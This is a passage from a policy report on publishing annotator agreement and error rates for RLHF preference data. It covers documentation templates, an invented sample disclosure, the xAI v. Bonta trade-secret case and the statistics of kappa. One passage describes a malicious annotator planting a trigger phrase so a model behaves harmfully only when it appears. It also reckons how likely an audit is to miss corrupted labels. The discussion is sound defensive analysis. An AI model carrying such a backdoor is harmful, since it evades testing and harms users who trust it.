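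The original data statement template did not include an agreement rate, but its third version suggests reporting one. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, list "metrics for inter-annotator agreement" among the information to provide, along with the guidelines the annotators followed. They also advise creators to publish the documentation whenever possible, even if the dataset is proprietary. That advice matters for alignment data, which companies rarely release.

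*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced model cards, which are one- or two-page descriptions of a model's uses, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues want annotator agreement reported in the documentation that accompanies the dataset, along with the annotators' instructions and pay. For the card itself, they accept that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". This leaves a gap when a company releases a model but keeps its preference data private, because there is no public dataset for the agreement rate to accompany.

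*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a template for crowdsourced data, has the most searching questions about labels. It asks how the developer defined and assessed annotation quality, how individual answers became final labels, and whether the developer has "conducted any analysis on disagreement patterns". Díaz and colleagues worry that a majority vote can erase the views of minority annotators. In their invented example, the developers of a dataset of 20,000 tweets recruit people who have experienced online harassment, tell them to expect disagreement, and screen out anyone who fails to mark several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. A reader who knew this would not take a low agreement rate as a sign of careless work.

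### Machine-readable formats and standards

Croissant is a common machine-readable format for describing datasets. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) presents an extension with fields for the annotation process, the instructions and the annotators' demographics. If many developers filled in these fields, a researcher could search thousands of datasets for those with medically trained annotators, for example.

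The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a standard for public AI documentation. The first public draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July. Amironesei also co-wrote *CrowdWorkSheets*. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that it said might be the last. It then plans to submit the document to the American committee that works on international AI standards at ISO and IEC. Those two bodies already publish a voluntary series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, which a company can apply without publishing any results.

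The draft applies to public documentation even when the dataset is private, and it mentions preference tuning and RLHF as training stages where a developer might have used a dataset. Its default template recommends describing the "methodology regarding inter-annotator agreement". A developer could therefore write that two annotators judged a fifth of the items and that Cohen's kappa was calculated, without reporting its value. Describing how the developer detects mislabelled items is optional.

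Another field in the template comes closer to requiring a number. If a dataset has a defined use, a developer that claims to follow the template must give the methods and results of its quality assessments. But the developer chooses what to assess, so it could report how evenly the data covers different topics and say nothing about wrong labels. When the dataset appears in a model's documentation, Amironesei and Dunietz also let the developer relax the dataset requirements for information it cannot reveal. Following the standard would also be voluntary.

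### The proposal for RLHF

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) contains the proposal closest to this report's question. It lists what companies should disclose, to the public, to auditors or to both, when they use RLHF to train models for high-stakes or safety-critical applications. On human feedback, the list covers how the company selected and trained annotators, how it chose the examples, what type of feedback it collected, and "measures taken for quality assurance in feedback collection and inter-rater consistency". On the reward model, it covers how the company modelled disagreement and how the model performed in tests. The remaining items concern the finished model, audits, expected failures and plans for monitoring.

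Casper and colleagues want companies to report their quality measures so that readers can be sure the measures were effective. A company could meet the literal request without giving any results, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether the measures worked without an agreement rate or the result of an audit.

The item on disagreement matters because developers can turn the same votes into quite different training signals. Suppose ten annotators judge a pair of responses, and six prefer A while four prefer B. If the developer trains on all ten votes, the reward model fits them best when it predicts a 60% chance of choosing A, which by the formula given earlier means a score gap of

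$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the pair looks like a clear win for A, and training widens the gap. If it discards contested pairs, the reward model learns nothing from this one. Three developers could report the same agreement rate and train three different reward models. Readers also can't tell from the gap of 0.41 whether the four dissenters made a mistake or sincerely wanted a different kind of answer. Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model can capture the majority's preferences and suppress the minority's as noise.

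### The accountability argument

The argument for publication is that labels define the behaviour that training rewards, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Buyers, researchers and regulators therefore cannot tell whether the labelling was done carefully. Published agreement and error rates would let them compare developers, and would give developers a reason to improve.

Labels largely define a model's behaviour. A company's published principles describe how its model ought to act, but annotators decide what those principles mean in a particular case. If the principles call for supportive replies to people who mention self-harm, and annotators keep choosing curt refusals, the model learns to refuse curtly. However, the initial training text, model-written documents and safety filters also shape behaviour, and the case for publishing the figures would be much weaker if training averaged out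 most wrong labels.

Outsiders cannot inspect the labels behind most commercial models, so a published error rate may be the only evidence they have of the labels' quality. For an open dataset such as HelpSteer3, a published rate would save them some work, because they could otherwise download the comparisons and relabel a sample themselves.

Bender and Friedman illustrate the buyer's problem with an invented case. A university hospital in the American Midwest builds a system that scans tweets for early signs of infectious disease, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system leads the Abuja doctors to order unnecessary tests and fails to detect local health trends. One component, which identifies the language of each tweet, was trained on edited American and British English, so it discards most tweets from Abuja as "not English". If the documentation had described that training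 data, the hospital's IT staff could have spotted the mismatch before installing the system.

That case is about whose language the data covers rather than whether its labels are right, but a company buying a chatbot is in a similar position. Two suppliers can truthfully write that "trained annotators compared responses and reviewers checked their work" even if one has 3% of its labels wrong and the other has 30%. Regulators are better placed than buyers because Chinese inspectors and the European Commission can already ask for more information.

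Mitchell and colleagues argue that if reporting becomes standard, potential users can make well-informed comparisons between models. To make label figures comparable, developers must use the same measure on similar items and calculate it before removing contested items. Comparisons within one company's data, such as between topics or between successive releases under the same instructions, are easier to defend.

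There is little evidence that publishing the figures would make developers improve. Gebru and colleagues expect datasheets to help creators "distinguish themselves as prioritizing transparency and accountability". Amironesei and Dunietz add that staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement. *What's documented in AI* (2024), which analyzed about 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. That suggests some users reward documentation, but downloading a free model is a much smaller decision than buying a chatbot for a hospital, and the finding concerns model cards in general, not agreement or error rates.

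Compulsory documentation can also create bad incentives. Bender and Friedman imagine a research association requiring standardised data statements for publication in 2028. In their scenario, papers from under-represented regions decline because reviewers reject them for incomplete statements, and other researchers stop building new datasets and reuse old ones, whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman therefore want data statements to be in wide use before anyone standardises them. A badly written rule on label figures could likewise lead a developer with a poor agreement rate to stop asking for second opinions, so that it had no rate to report. Any rule would need to make developers report how many items had two independent labels.

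### Why not just test the finished model?

One objection is that people use the model, not the data, so outsiders should test how the model behaves. Testing has a good record. Gebru and colleagues recount a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. The study's researchers found this by testing the products, without seeing the training data.

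But a test only covers the situations that the testers think of. Casper and colleagues write that "passing an evaluation is not proof of safety". They describe how a malicious annotator could prefer harmful responses whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, so that the model behaves well until someone uses the phrase. They add that nobody yet knows how feasible this is in RLHF. Testers who did not know the phrase would probably miss the harmful behavior.

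An error rate would not help much in that case either. If 100 of 300,000 labels were malicious, a random audit of 400 labels would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including any of them. It would be more useful to know how the company selected its annotators and whether it checked each person's work separately.

A stronger reply is that many tests also depend on labels, because someone has to decide whether the model's answer was safe or helpful. If the testers share the annotators' bias towards long answers, a model that has learned to ramble will score well. Giving testers more time does not fix this by itself. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Developers who publish test results should therefore also report agreement and error rates for the test labels, unless a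 program can check the answers.

Figures about the data can also help explain a bad test result. Bender and Friedman describe a system that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. It rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because it had learned its word associations from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words. Similarly, if a chatbot handles questions about self-harm badly, the agreement rate for that topic would help show whether the annotators were confused or the fault lies elsewhere.

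Annotator agreement and error rates are most useful for judging how far to trust a test and for finding the cause when a model fails one. They do not replace testing. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would learn more from a good test on its own patients' questions than from comparing the chatbots' annotator agreement rates.

### A sample entry

Suppose the imaginary company's 73% agreement rate and its audit of 400 labels both come from its set of 10,000 safety comparisons. Its published entry could fit on one page.

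| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Safety comparisons, version 1; 10,000 items |
| Source | Vendor staff wrote the prompts; two earlier versions of the chatbot wrote the responses, shown in random order |
| Annotators | 85 contractors on hourly pay; none with clinical training |
| Instructions | Version 4, with no changes during collection |
| Second labels | A random 20% of items in each topic; annotators worked independently |
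| Disagreements | A third annotator chose between the two labels; the training data contains only the final label |
| Audit | A random 4% of final labels in each topic; two outside specialists judged each item without seeing its label, and a third settled their disagreements |
| Exclusions | 600 of the original 10,600 items: both responses were unsafe in 380, and the request was harmless in 220; none because annotators disagreed |
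| Use in training | Trained the reward model; all labels had equal weight |

The figures follow by topic, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Topic | Items | Items with two labels | Agreement | Labels in audit | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2,000 | 400 | 88% (84–91%) | 80 | 4, or 5% (2–12%) |
| Fraud and hacking | 5,000 | 1,000 | 76% (73–79%) | 200 | 17, or 8.5% (5–13%) |
| Self-harm | 3,000 | 600 | 58% (54–62%) | 120 | 27, or 22.5% (16–31%) |
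| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 73% (71–75%) | 400 | 48, or 12% (9–16%) |

A charity that wanted a chatbot for a crisis line would look at the self-harm row. Agreement there is 58%, which is a kappa of only about 0.16, because chance agreement is about 50% when the responses are in random order. For weapons, kappa is about 0.76. The overall agreement rate of 73% doesn't show this difference. The charity could ask the company why nobody with clinical training judged the self-harm items, and the company could relabel those 3,000 items instead of all 10,000.

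The intervals stop readers from drawing conclusions that the audit cannot support. The weapons labels appear to just meet the 5% limit in the Chinese annotation standard, but with only 80 labels checked, the true error rate could easily be 10%. The error rate for the self-harm labels is far over the limit even at the low end of its interval.

Publishing both figures also lets readers check one against the other. If annotators make mistakes independently, and equally often on every item within a topic, the agreement rates imply that a single annotator is wrong on about 6% of weapons items, 14% of fraud and hacking items and 30% of self-harm items. If the third annotator always chose correctly when settling disagreements, about 15% of the final labels should be wrong. The audit's estimate was 12%, with an interval that reaches 16%, so the figures are compatible. If the company had reported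 a 2% error rate with the same agreement rates, readers would have good reason to ask whether the auditors shared the annotators' mistakes.

Most of the cost comes from producing the figures. The second labels add 2,000 judgements to the original 10,000, and settling the disagreements adds another 540. The audit needs at least 800 judgements from specialists, who charge more. A company that already does this work would only have to write it up. The entry leaves out the prompts, the responses and the text of the instructions, so a competitor could not train a model on it. Gebru and colleagues concede that documentation takes time and can accidentally reveal proprietary information, but they believe the benefits to the field significantly outweigh these drawbacks.

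## The trade-secret case against compulsory publication

Companies would bear the risk of revealing proprietary information, and they may not share Gebru and colleagues' view that the benefits outweigh that risk. In its lawsuit challenging AB 2013, xAI argues that even a summary of its training data could reveal trade secrets. A company could make most of the same arguments against a law requiring disclosure of annotator agreement and error rates.

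### Why a company might keep the figures secret

Companies spend money learning how to make things well partly because they expect to keep what they learn from their rivals. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that a developer with data its rivals lack will have a better model. It claims as secrets the sources of its data, the amount, and the methods used to clean it. It describes fine-tuning data as higher in quality than the data used earlier in training and more dependent on human work.

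The lawyers do not discuss annotator agreement, but the trade-secret argument would be strongest for figures that show which methods a company tried and how well each worked. Suppose a company's annotators agreed on 58% of self-harm comparisons. The company wrote longer instructions, which made no difference, and then paid a crisis counsellor to train the annotators, which raised agreement to 80%. If it had to publish the rate for each round and describe what had changed, a rival could skip the longer instructions and hire a counsellor straight away.

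Forced publication is also irreversible. A legislature that regretted it could repeal the law, but nobody could make the information secret again.

xAI adds that the public would gain little in return, because customers care about how a model performs and only competitors have the expertise to use details of its data. That is more plausible for a list of datasets than for label-quality figures. A charity choosing a chatbot for a crisis line does not need engineers to see why a 22.5% error rate on self-harm matters.

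### What counts as a trade secret

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI says it makes such efforts by having employees sign confidentiality agreements, letting them open only the datasets they need and only while a project lasts, and running simulated security breaches. The imaginary company could protect its agreement rate the same way. Protecting its annotation instructions would be harder, because every annotator has to read them.

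It is less clear that a single percentage has the kind of value that trade-secret law protects. Knowing the 73% agreement rate would not by itself help a rival label data better. The company might still lose customers if it published the rate, but the Supreme Court treated that as a different kind of loss in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide-data case that xAI relies on. The Court explained in a footnote that if published data shows a product to be harmful and sales fall, the company loses money because customers value the product less, not because competitors gained an advantage. That loss is not the taking of a trade secret. By this reasoning, the imaginary company could not protect its self-harm error rate merely because charities would stop buying its product.

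xAI also points out that judges have restricted access to training data in other lawsuits, such as the authors' case against OpenAI, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. That supports secrecy for the data itself. It is weaker support for keeping back a statistic about the data.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day xAI posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. On 16 January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law until the case was over. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win on at least one of three claims.

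xAI first claims that AB 2013 takes the company's property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that trade secrets can be such property. xAI argues that the owner of a trade secret owns the right to exclude others from it, so compulsory publication destroys the whole property. xAI began investing in data in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and the law gives the company no way to mark anything as confidential.

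The second claim is compelled speech. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak, even to state facts. Of the precedents xAI cites, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is the most useful for label-quality figures. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of the money they collected reached charities. The Supreme Court applied its strictest test and struck the requirement down, even though the percentage was a plain fact. However, the Court treated charitable appeals as fully protected speech, and a statement about a commercial product may get less protection.

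Third, xAI claims the law is too vague to follow. The Legislature did not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI could sue because it faced a real risk of enforcement, which California had not ruled out. He also accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. If he applied the same standard to label-quality figures, a company would have to explain how a rival could use its specific figure, such as 73%.

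xAI's speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the disclosures help people choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. According to PPC Land, he thought it "strained credulity" to say that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from information about its datasets. But he lacked the evidence to decide whether California had demanded more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), which falls short of the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires.

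On vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He added that a list of required topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In its opening brief in May, it argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Bonta replied in July that facts which help consumers compare models are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the brief). The court heard the appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training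 data?*

The Supreme Court could change the rules. Bernal relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report and justify their prices. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the companies' property claim, reasoning that firms in a heavily regulated industry cannot reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In June the justices asked for the federal government's opinion (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

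xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), its lawyers point out that pesticides were heavily regulated too, yet the Court found in *Monsanto* that the company could expect confidentiality. But the government had explicitly promised Monsanto confidentiality for the data in question. The Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the law, because by then the company knew the government might disclose it. A label-quality rule that covered only data collected after its announcement would therefore be much safer than AB 2013, which reaches back to models released in 2022.

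### The Zauderer test

The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). If a lawyer advertised that clients would pay no fee unless they won, Ohio required the ad to say whether losing clients would owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding such facts.

Three tests are in play in the xAI case.

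| Test | What the state has to show | Who applies it to AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* | The required statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Campaigners who support the law |

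The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), which filed a brief for California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. xAI replies that the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to correct misleading advertisements, when a company has already chosen to speak. The Ninth Circuit has rejected that limit in earlier cases, so for now a California rule on annotation quality would probably qualify for *Zauderer*'s lenient test if the required figures were purely factual.

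An agreement rate can be purely factual even though calculating it involves choices. "Two annotators independently chose the same response on 1,460 of 2,000 randomly selected comparisons" is either true or false. A company could instead report Cohen's kappa, or leave out the most contested pairs, and those figures would also be true if it explained what it had done. Food companies also have to choose a serving size before they can state the calories per serving.

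A bigger legal problem arises if the state chooses the measure. Courts recognise an exception for statements that are literally true but misleading. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that AB 2013 avoids the exception because companies write their own disclosures and can add explanations. If the state prescribed a single formula to make companies comparable, they could still explain the result but not choose the measure. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of responses unsafe and agree on 94% of all responses. Kappa is only 0.37, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance. A company that had to publish only kappa could reasonably object. Requiring kappa, the raw agreement rate and the underlying counts would answer most of that objection.

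Error rates are easier to challenge, since "wrong" can be a matter of opinion. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because reputable scientific bodies disagreed about the risk. A company could likewise object to having to call 48 of its labels wrong if other specialists would have accepted some of them. Its objection would be weaker if it only had to name the auditors and state that they disagreed with 48 of 400 labels.

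Requiring figures by topic could cause legal trouble if the state chose politically contested topics. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that AB 2013 differs from that law because it does not make companies express views on contested subjects. That argument would be weaker for a rule that required an error rate for "disinformation", because the company would first have to decide which statements count as disinformation. A rule that required an error rate for instructions on making weapons would be easier to defend.

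### What a rival could learn

The table lists possible disclosures, from the weakest case for secrecy to the strongest.

| Disclosure | What a rival could infer | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement and error rates | Roughly how noisy the labels are | Very weak |
| Rates by topic | Which topics the company's annotators find hard | Weak |
| Number of items by topic | How the company divided its labelling budget | Moderate |
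| Vendor's name | Where to buy similar labels | Moderate |
| Vendor's prices | How much the company spent, and what to offer the vendor | Strong |
| Annotation instructions | How the company wants its model to handle hard cases | Strong |
| Sample items | What its prompts and responses look like; with enough items, usable training data | Strong for a few, very strong for many |

The overall rates have the weakest claim to secrecy. OpenAI and NVIDIA have published agreement rates voluntarily. These examples are imperfect evidence, because OpenAI published in 2022, when far less money was at stake, and NVIDIA mainly sells chips, so it benefits when other companies train models. But a company that claimed that its 73% agreement rate was a valuable secret would need to explain why OpenAI's almost identical rate has not helped anyone copy ChatGPT.

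Item counts are closer to what xAI wants to protect. xAI argues that rivals who knew the size of its datasets could work out what they lacked and fill the gaps. The imaginary company's sample entry lists 5,000 comparisons on fraud and hacking and 2,000 on weapons, so a rival could copy those proportions.

Removing the numbers might not hide them, because a rival could estimate them from the confidence intervals. If a rate $p$ has a 95% interval of about $\pm h$, the number of items behind it is roughly

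$$n \approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

For self-harm, agreement was 58% and the interval was about 4 points either side, which gives 585 items with two labels. The company also disclosed that it collected second labels for 20% of items in each topic, so the rival would estimate about 2,900 self-harm items in total, compared with a true number of 3,000. The same calculation gives about 3,900 items for fraud and hacking, compared with a true number of 5,000, because rounding the interval makes a large difference. Even so, the rival could tell which topic was larger. The company could prevent this by collecting second labels for the same number of items in every topic, so that the width of the interval would no longer depend on the size of the topic.

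A rival could use the annotation instructions immediately. The imaginary company is on its fourth version, and each revision presumably fixed a problem that annotators had run into. A rival who read the latest version would get the solutions without having to make the same mistakes. NVIDIA's team published the HelpSteer3 instructions anyway, so secrecy is not essential to collecting good data. Still, a law that forced every company to publish its instructions would take away something valuable, though it would also help outside readers interpret the figures. A short description of the main rules, such as "put safety before helpfulness", would give those readers some of that benefit.

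Sample items are the most sensitive, because real prompts may contain users' private information and real safety data may include dangerous answers. A few samples would help readers understand what annotators disagreed about, but the company could use invented examples instead.

### Vendors, small developers and attackers

Publication could also harm the vendor, which may have had no say in it. If the imaginary company named its vendor next to a 12% error rate, the vendor's other customers might blame it for faults in the company's instructions. Leaving out the name would usually protect the vendor, but AB 2013 already requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of datasets, and readers could combine the two disclosures. The vendor also helps settle the instructions, so they may contain its own know-how. New contracts can allow for disclosures required by law, but a rule that covered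 old data would expose vendors that had sold labels on a promise of confidentiality.

Small developers have a stronger complaint about cost than xAI does. xAI says it would have to spend substantial time and resources finding and summarising records of its datasets, especially for older models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology responds that xAI was recently valued at $250 billion and has already posted a disclosure without going out of business. That is a fair answer to xAI, but not to a company with five employees, and AB 2013 does not exempt small developers.

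Label audits take proportionally more work for small datasets, because the precision of an error rate depends mainly on how many labels the auditors check. If two specialists each check the same 400 labels, they make 800 judgements. That is less than 0.3% of the work of labelling 300,000 comparisons once, but 27% of the work of labelling 3,000. Lawmakers could let small developers check 100 labels instead, which would still be enough to show a serious problem. If 12 of the 100 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from 7% to 20%, compared with 9% to 16% if 48 of 400 were wrong.

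Attackers might also use published error rates by topic to find where a chatbot's safety training is weakest, for example to get help with fraud. For broad topics the rates would add little, because an attacker can already try requests on the public chatbot and see which ones work. The labels are also an imperfect guide to the finished model, which may have other safeguards. The risk grows as the categories get narrower. If a company reported that annotators had accepted 60% of dangerous answers to questions about a named poison in a particular language, an attacker would know what to try first.

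Publishing the audit method might also help a dishonest annotator, although probably not much. If an annotator corrupted 20 labels, an audit of a random 4% of all labels would have about a 44% chance of missing all 20. Knowing the percentage would let the annotator calculate those odds, but would not reveal which labels the auditors would check.

### Ranges, delay and redaction

Legislators could require label-quality figures in a form that protects more of a company's know-how. AB 2013 already lets developers give the number of data points as a range, and a label rule could do the same for the number of items in each topic. Ranges work less well for error rates. A band of 5% to 25% would cover both the imaginary company's rate for fraud and hacking and its rate for self-harm, so the charity could not tell the two apart. Five-point bands would separate them, but a rival would gain little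 more from the exact rates.

Delaying publication would protect a company's recent methods, but buyers would get the figures too late. xAI says it released Grok-2 in August 2024 and Grok-4 in July 2025. If it had published label-quality figures a year after each release, those for Grok-2 would have appeared after Grok-4 was on sale. A delay makes more sense for a narrow weakness that attackers could exploit. Security researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an AI developer could relabel the affected items and retrain the model before disclosing the weakness.

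Redaction is more flexible. SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most powerful models, lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as they can without revealing the redacted material, they must describe what kind of material it is and justify removing it. They must also keep the full version for five years. A similar clause would answer xAI's complaint that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. The imaginary company could use it to remove its vendor's prices and the details of its instructions, but would struggle to justify removing the 73%.

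Other developers seem able to tolerate AB 2013 without such a clause. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from a campaign group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply. Both compete with xAI and presumably have secrets to protect. But a company can comply with AB 2013 in very general terms, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that they would accept a law that required exact figures.

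Redaction is open to abuse because the company decides what to remove. A developer with a high error rate could call it a trade secret, and outsiders would have to judge that claim without seeing the number. Legislators could prevent this by barring companies from redacting overall agreement and error rates, or by having an official check each redaction against the full version.

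## The case that the figures would mislead

A law requiring every company to publish its annotator agreement and error rates in full could leave buyers worse informed. For example, a charity might prefer a chatbot with 84% agreement to one with 73%, even if the first company got its higher figure only by deleting some of the pairs its annotators disagreed about. Some critics think the figures measure the wrong thing, because annotators often have good reason to disagree. Others worry that the figures depend on which items a company picks, and that a company can raise them without improving any labels.

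### Disagreement can be information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people to read medical sentences and choose the relation between two highlighted terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. In another sentence, antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used the insecticide DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Annotators disagreed about this sentence because it only hints at what antibiotics do. Aroyo and Welty could tell from the disagreement that the sentence was vague, which they would not have learned from one label per sentence.

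They also found that experts can supply the wrong reference label. One sentence said only that a doctor was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled it as stating that one causes the other, because they knew that to be true. Non-experts read the sentence literally and marked no relation. An auditor who used the experts' labels as the reference would have counted the literal reading as an error.

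Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that AI researchers wrongly assume every item has a single true label. People also disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers.

Preference data has plenty of such questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these contested pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common cause was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. One user, for example, asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. In about a fifth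 of contested pairs, the prompt had more than one reasonable interpretation. Factual mistakes and other faults in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24% of the two samples respectively.

If a company reports 73% agreement, readers cannot tell whether the other 27% reflects careless work or differences in taste. That is a good reason to distrust the figure on its own, but some disagreement is error. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) defend legitimate variation but still separate it from mistakes such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, though they admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

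How worrying a low agreement rate is depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where two different answers mean somebody is wrong. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist language, where annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. Alignment data contains both kinds. A low agreement rate would be alarming if annotators were checking whether responses had followed a length limit, but unremarkable if they were choosing between poems.

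Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A company can therefore call disagreement legitimate and still train its model as if everyone had agreed. This gives readers who care about minority views a reason to want more disclosure about contested pairs.

### What the annotators are there to do

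The meaning of both figures also depends on why the company asked people to annotate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to represent the public and make decisions that bind the company. The table applies these roles to the two figures, with separate rows for evidence about facts and evidence about opinion.

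| Role | Example | What agreement measures | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | How consistently annotators apply the designers' wishes | A label the designers would overrule |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Whether annotators converge, perhaps on the truth | A label that conflicts with the facts |
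| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | How united the community is | A slip by an annotator, or a sample that does not resemble the community |
| Authority | Should the chatbot state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | How close the vote was | A slip, or an unfair procedure |

In the last two rows, a company that tried to raise agreement would damage its data. Similarly, a pollster who dropped everyone in the minority would get perfect agreement, but the poll would be useless because it would no longer measure the range of public opinion.

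Developers have given annotators different roles. OpenAI's team said it wanted InstructGPT's annotators to reflect the researchers' preferences, and screened candidates accordingly. Anthropic researchers on a project the same year mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. If Anthropic's annotators agreed less often than OpenAI's, that would not show that they had done worse work.

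A company could solve much of this by stating the annotators' role next to the figure. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, such as accuracy and offensiveness, and choosing a role for each. But the company would have to declare the role before collecting the labels. Otherwise, a company with 58% agreement on self-harm could claim afterwards that it had meant to survey public opinion.

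### The same agreement rate can go with very different kappas

Suppose two annotators label two sets of 1,000 responses as harmful or safe, and agree on 970 responses in each set. Each annotator marks 25 responses harmful in the first set and 500 in the second.

| | 2.5% marked harmful | Half marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 10 | 485 |
| Only the first says harmful | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second says harmful | 15 | 15 |
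| Both say safe | 960 | 485 |
| Agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95.1% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The annotators disagreed on 30 of every 1,000 responses in both sets, yet one kappa looks poor and the other excellent, because chance alone would produce almost all of the agreement in the first set. A company could improve its kappa by adding dangerous prompts until about half of the responses were harmful. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports that kappa was exactly zero on some tasks where the two annotators mostly agreed, because one of them had given every item the same label.

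Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer the coefficient Gwet's AC1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, explains that AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that is more stable when one label dominates. For two labels, the estimate is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of responses marked harmful. AC1 is 0.97 for the first set and 0.94 for the second.

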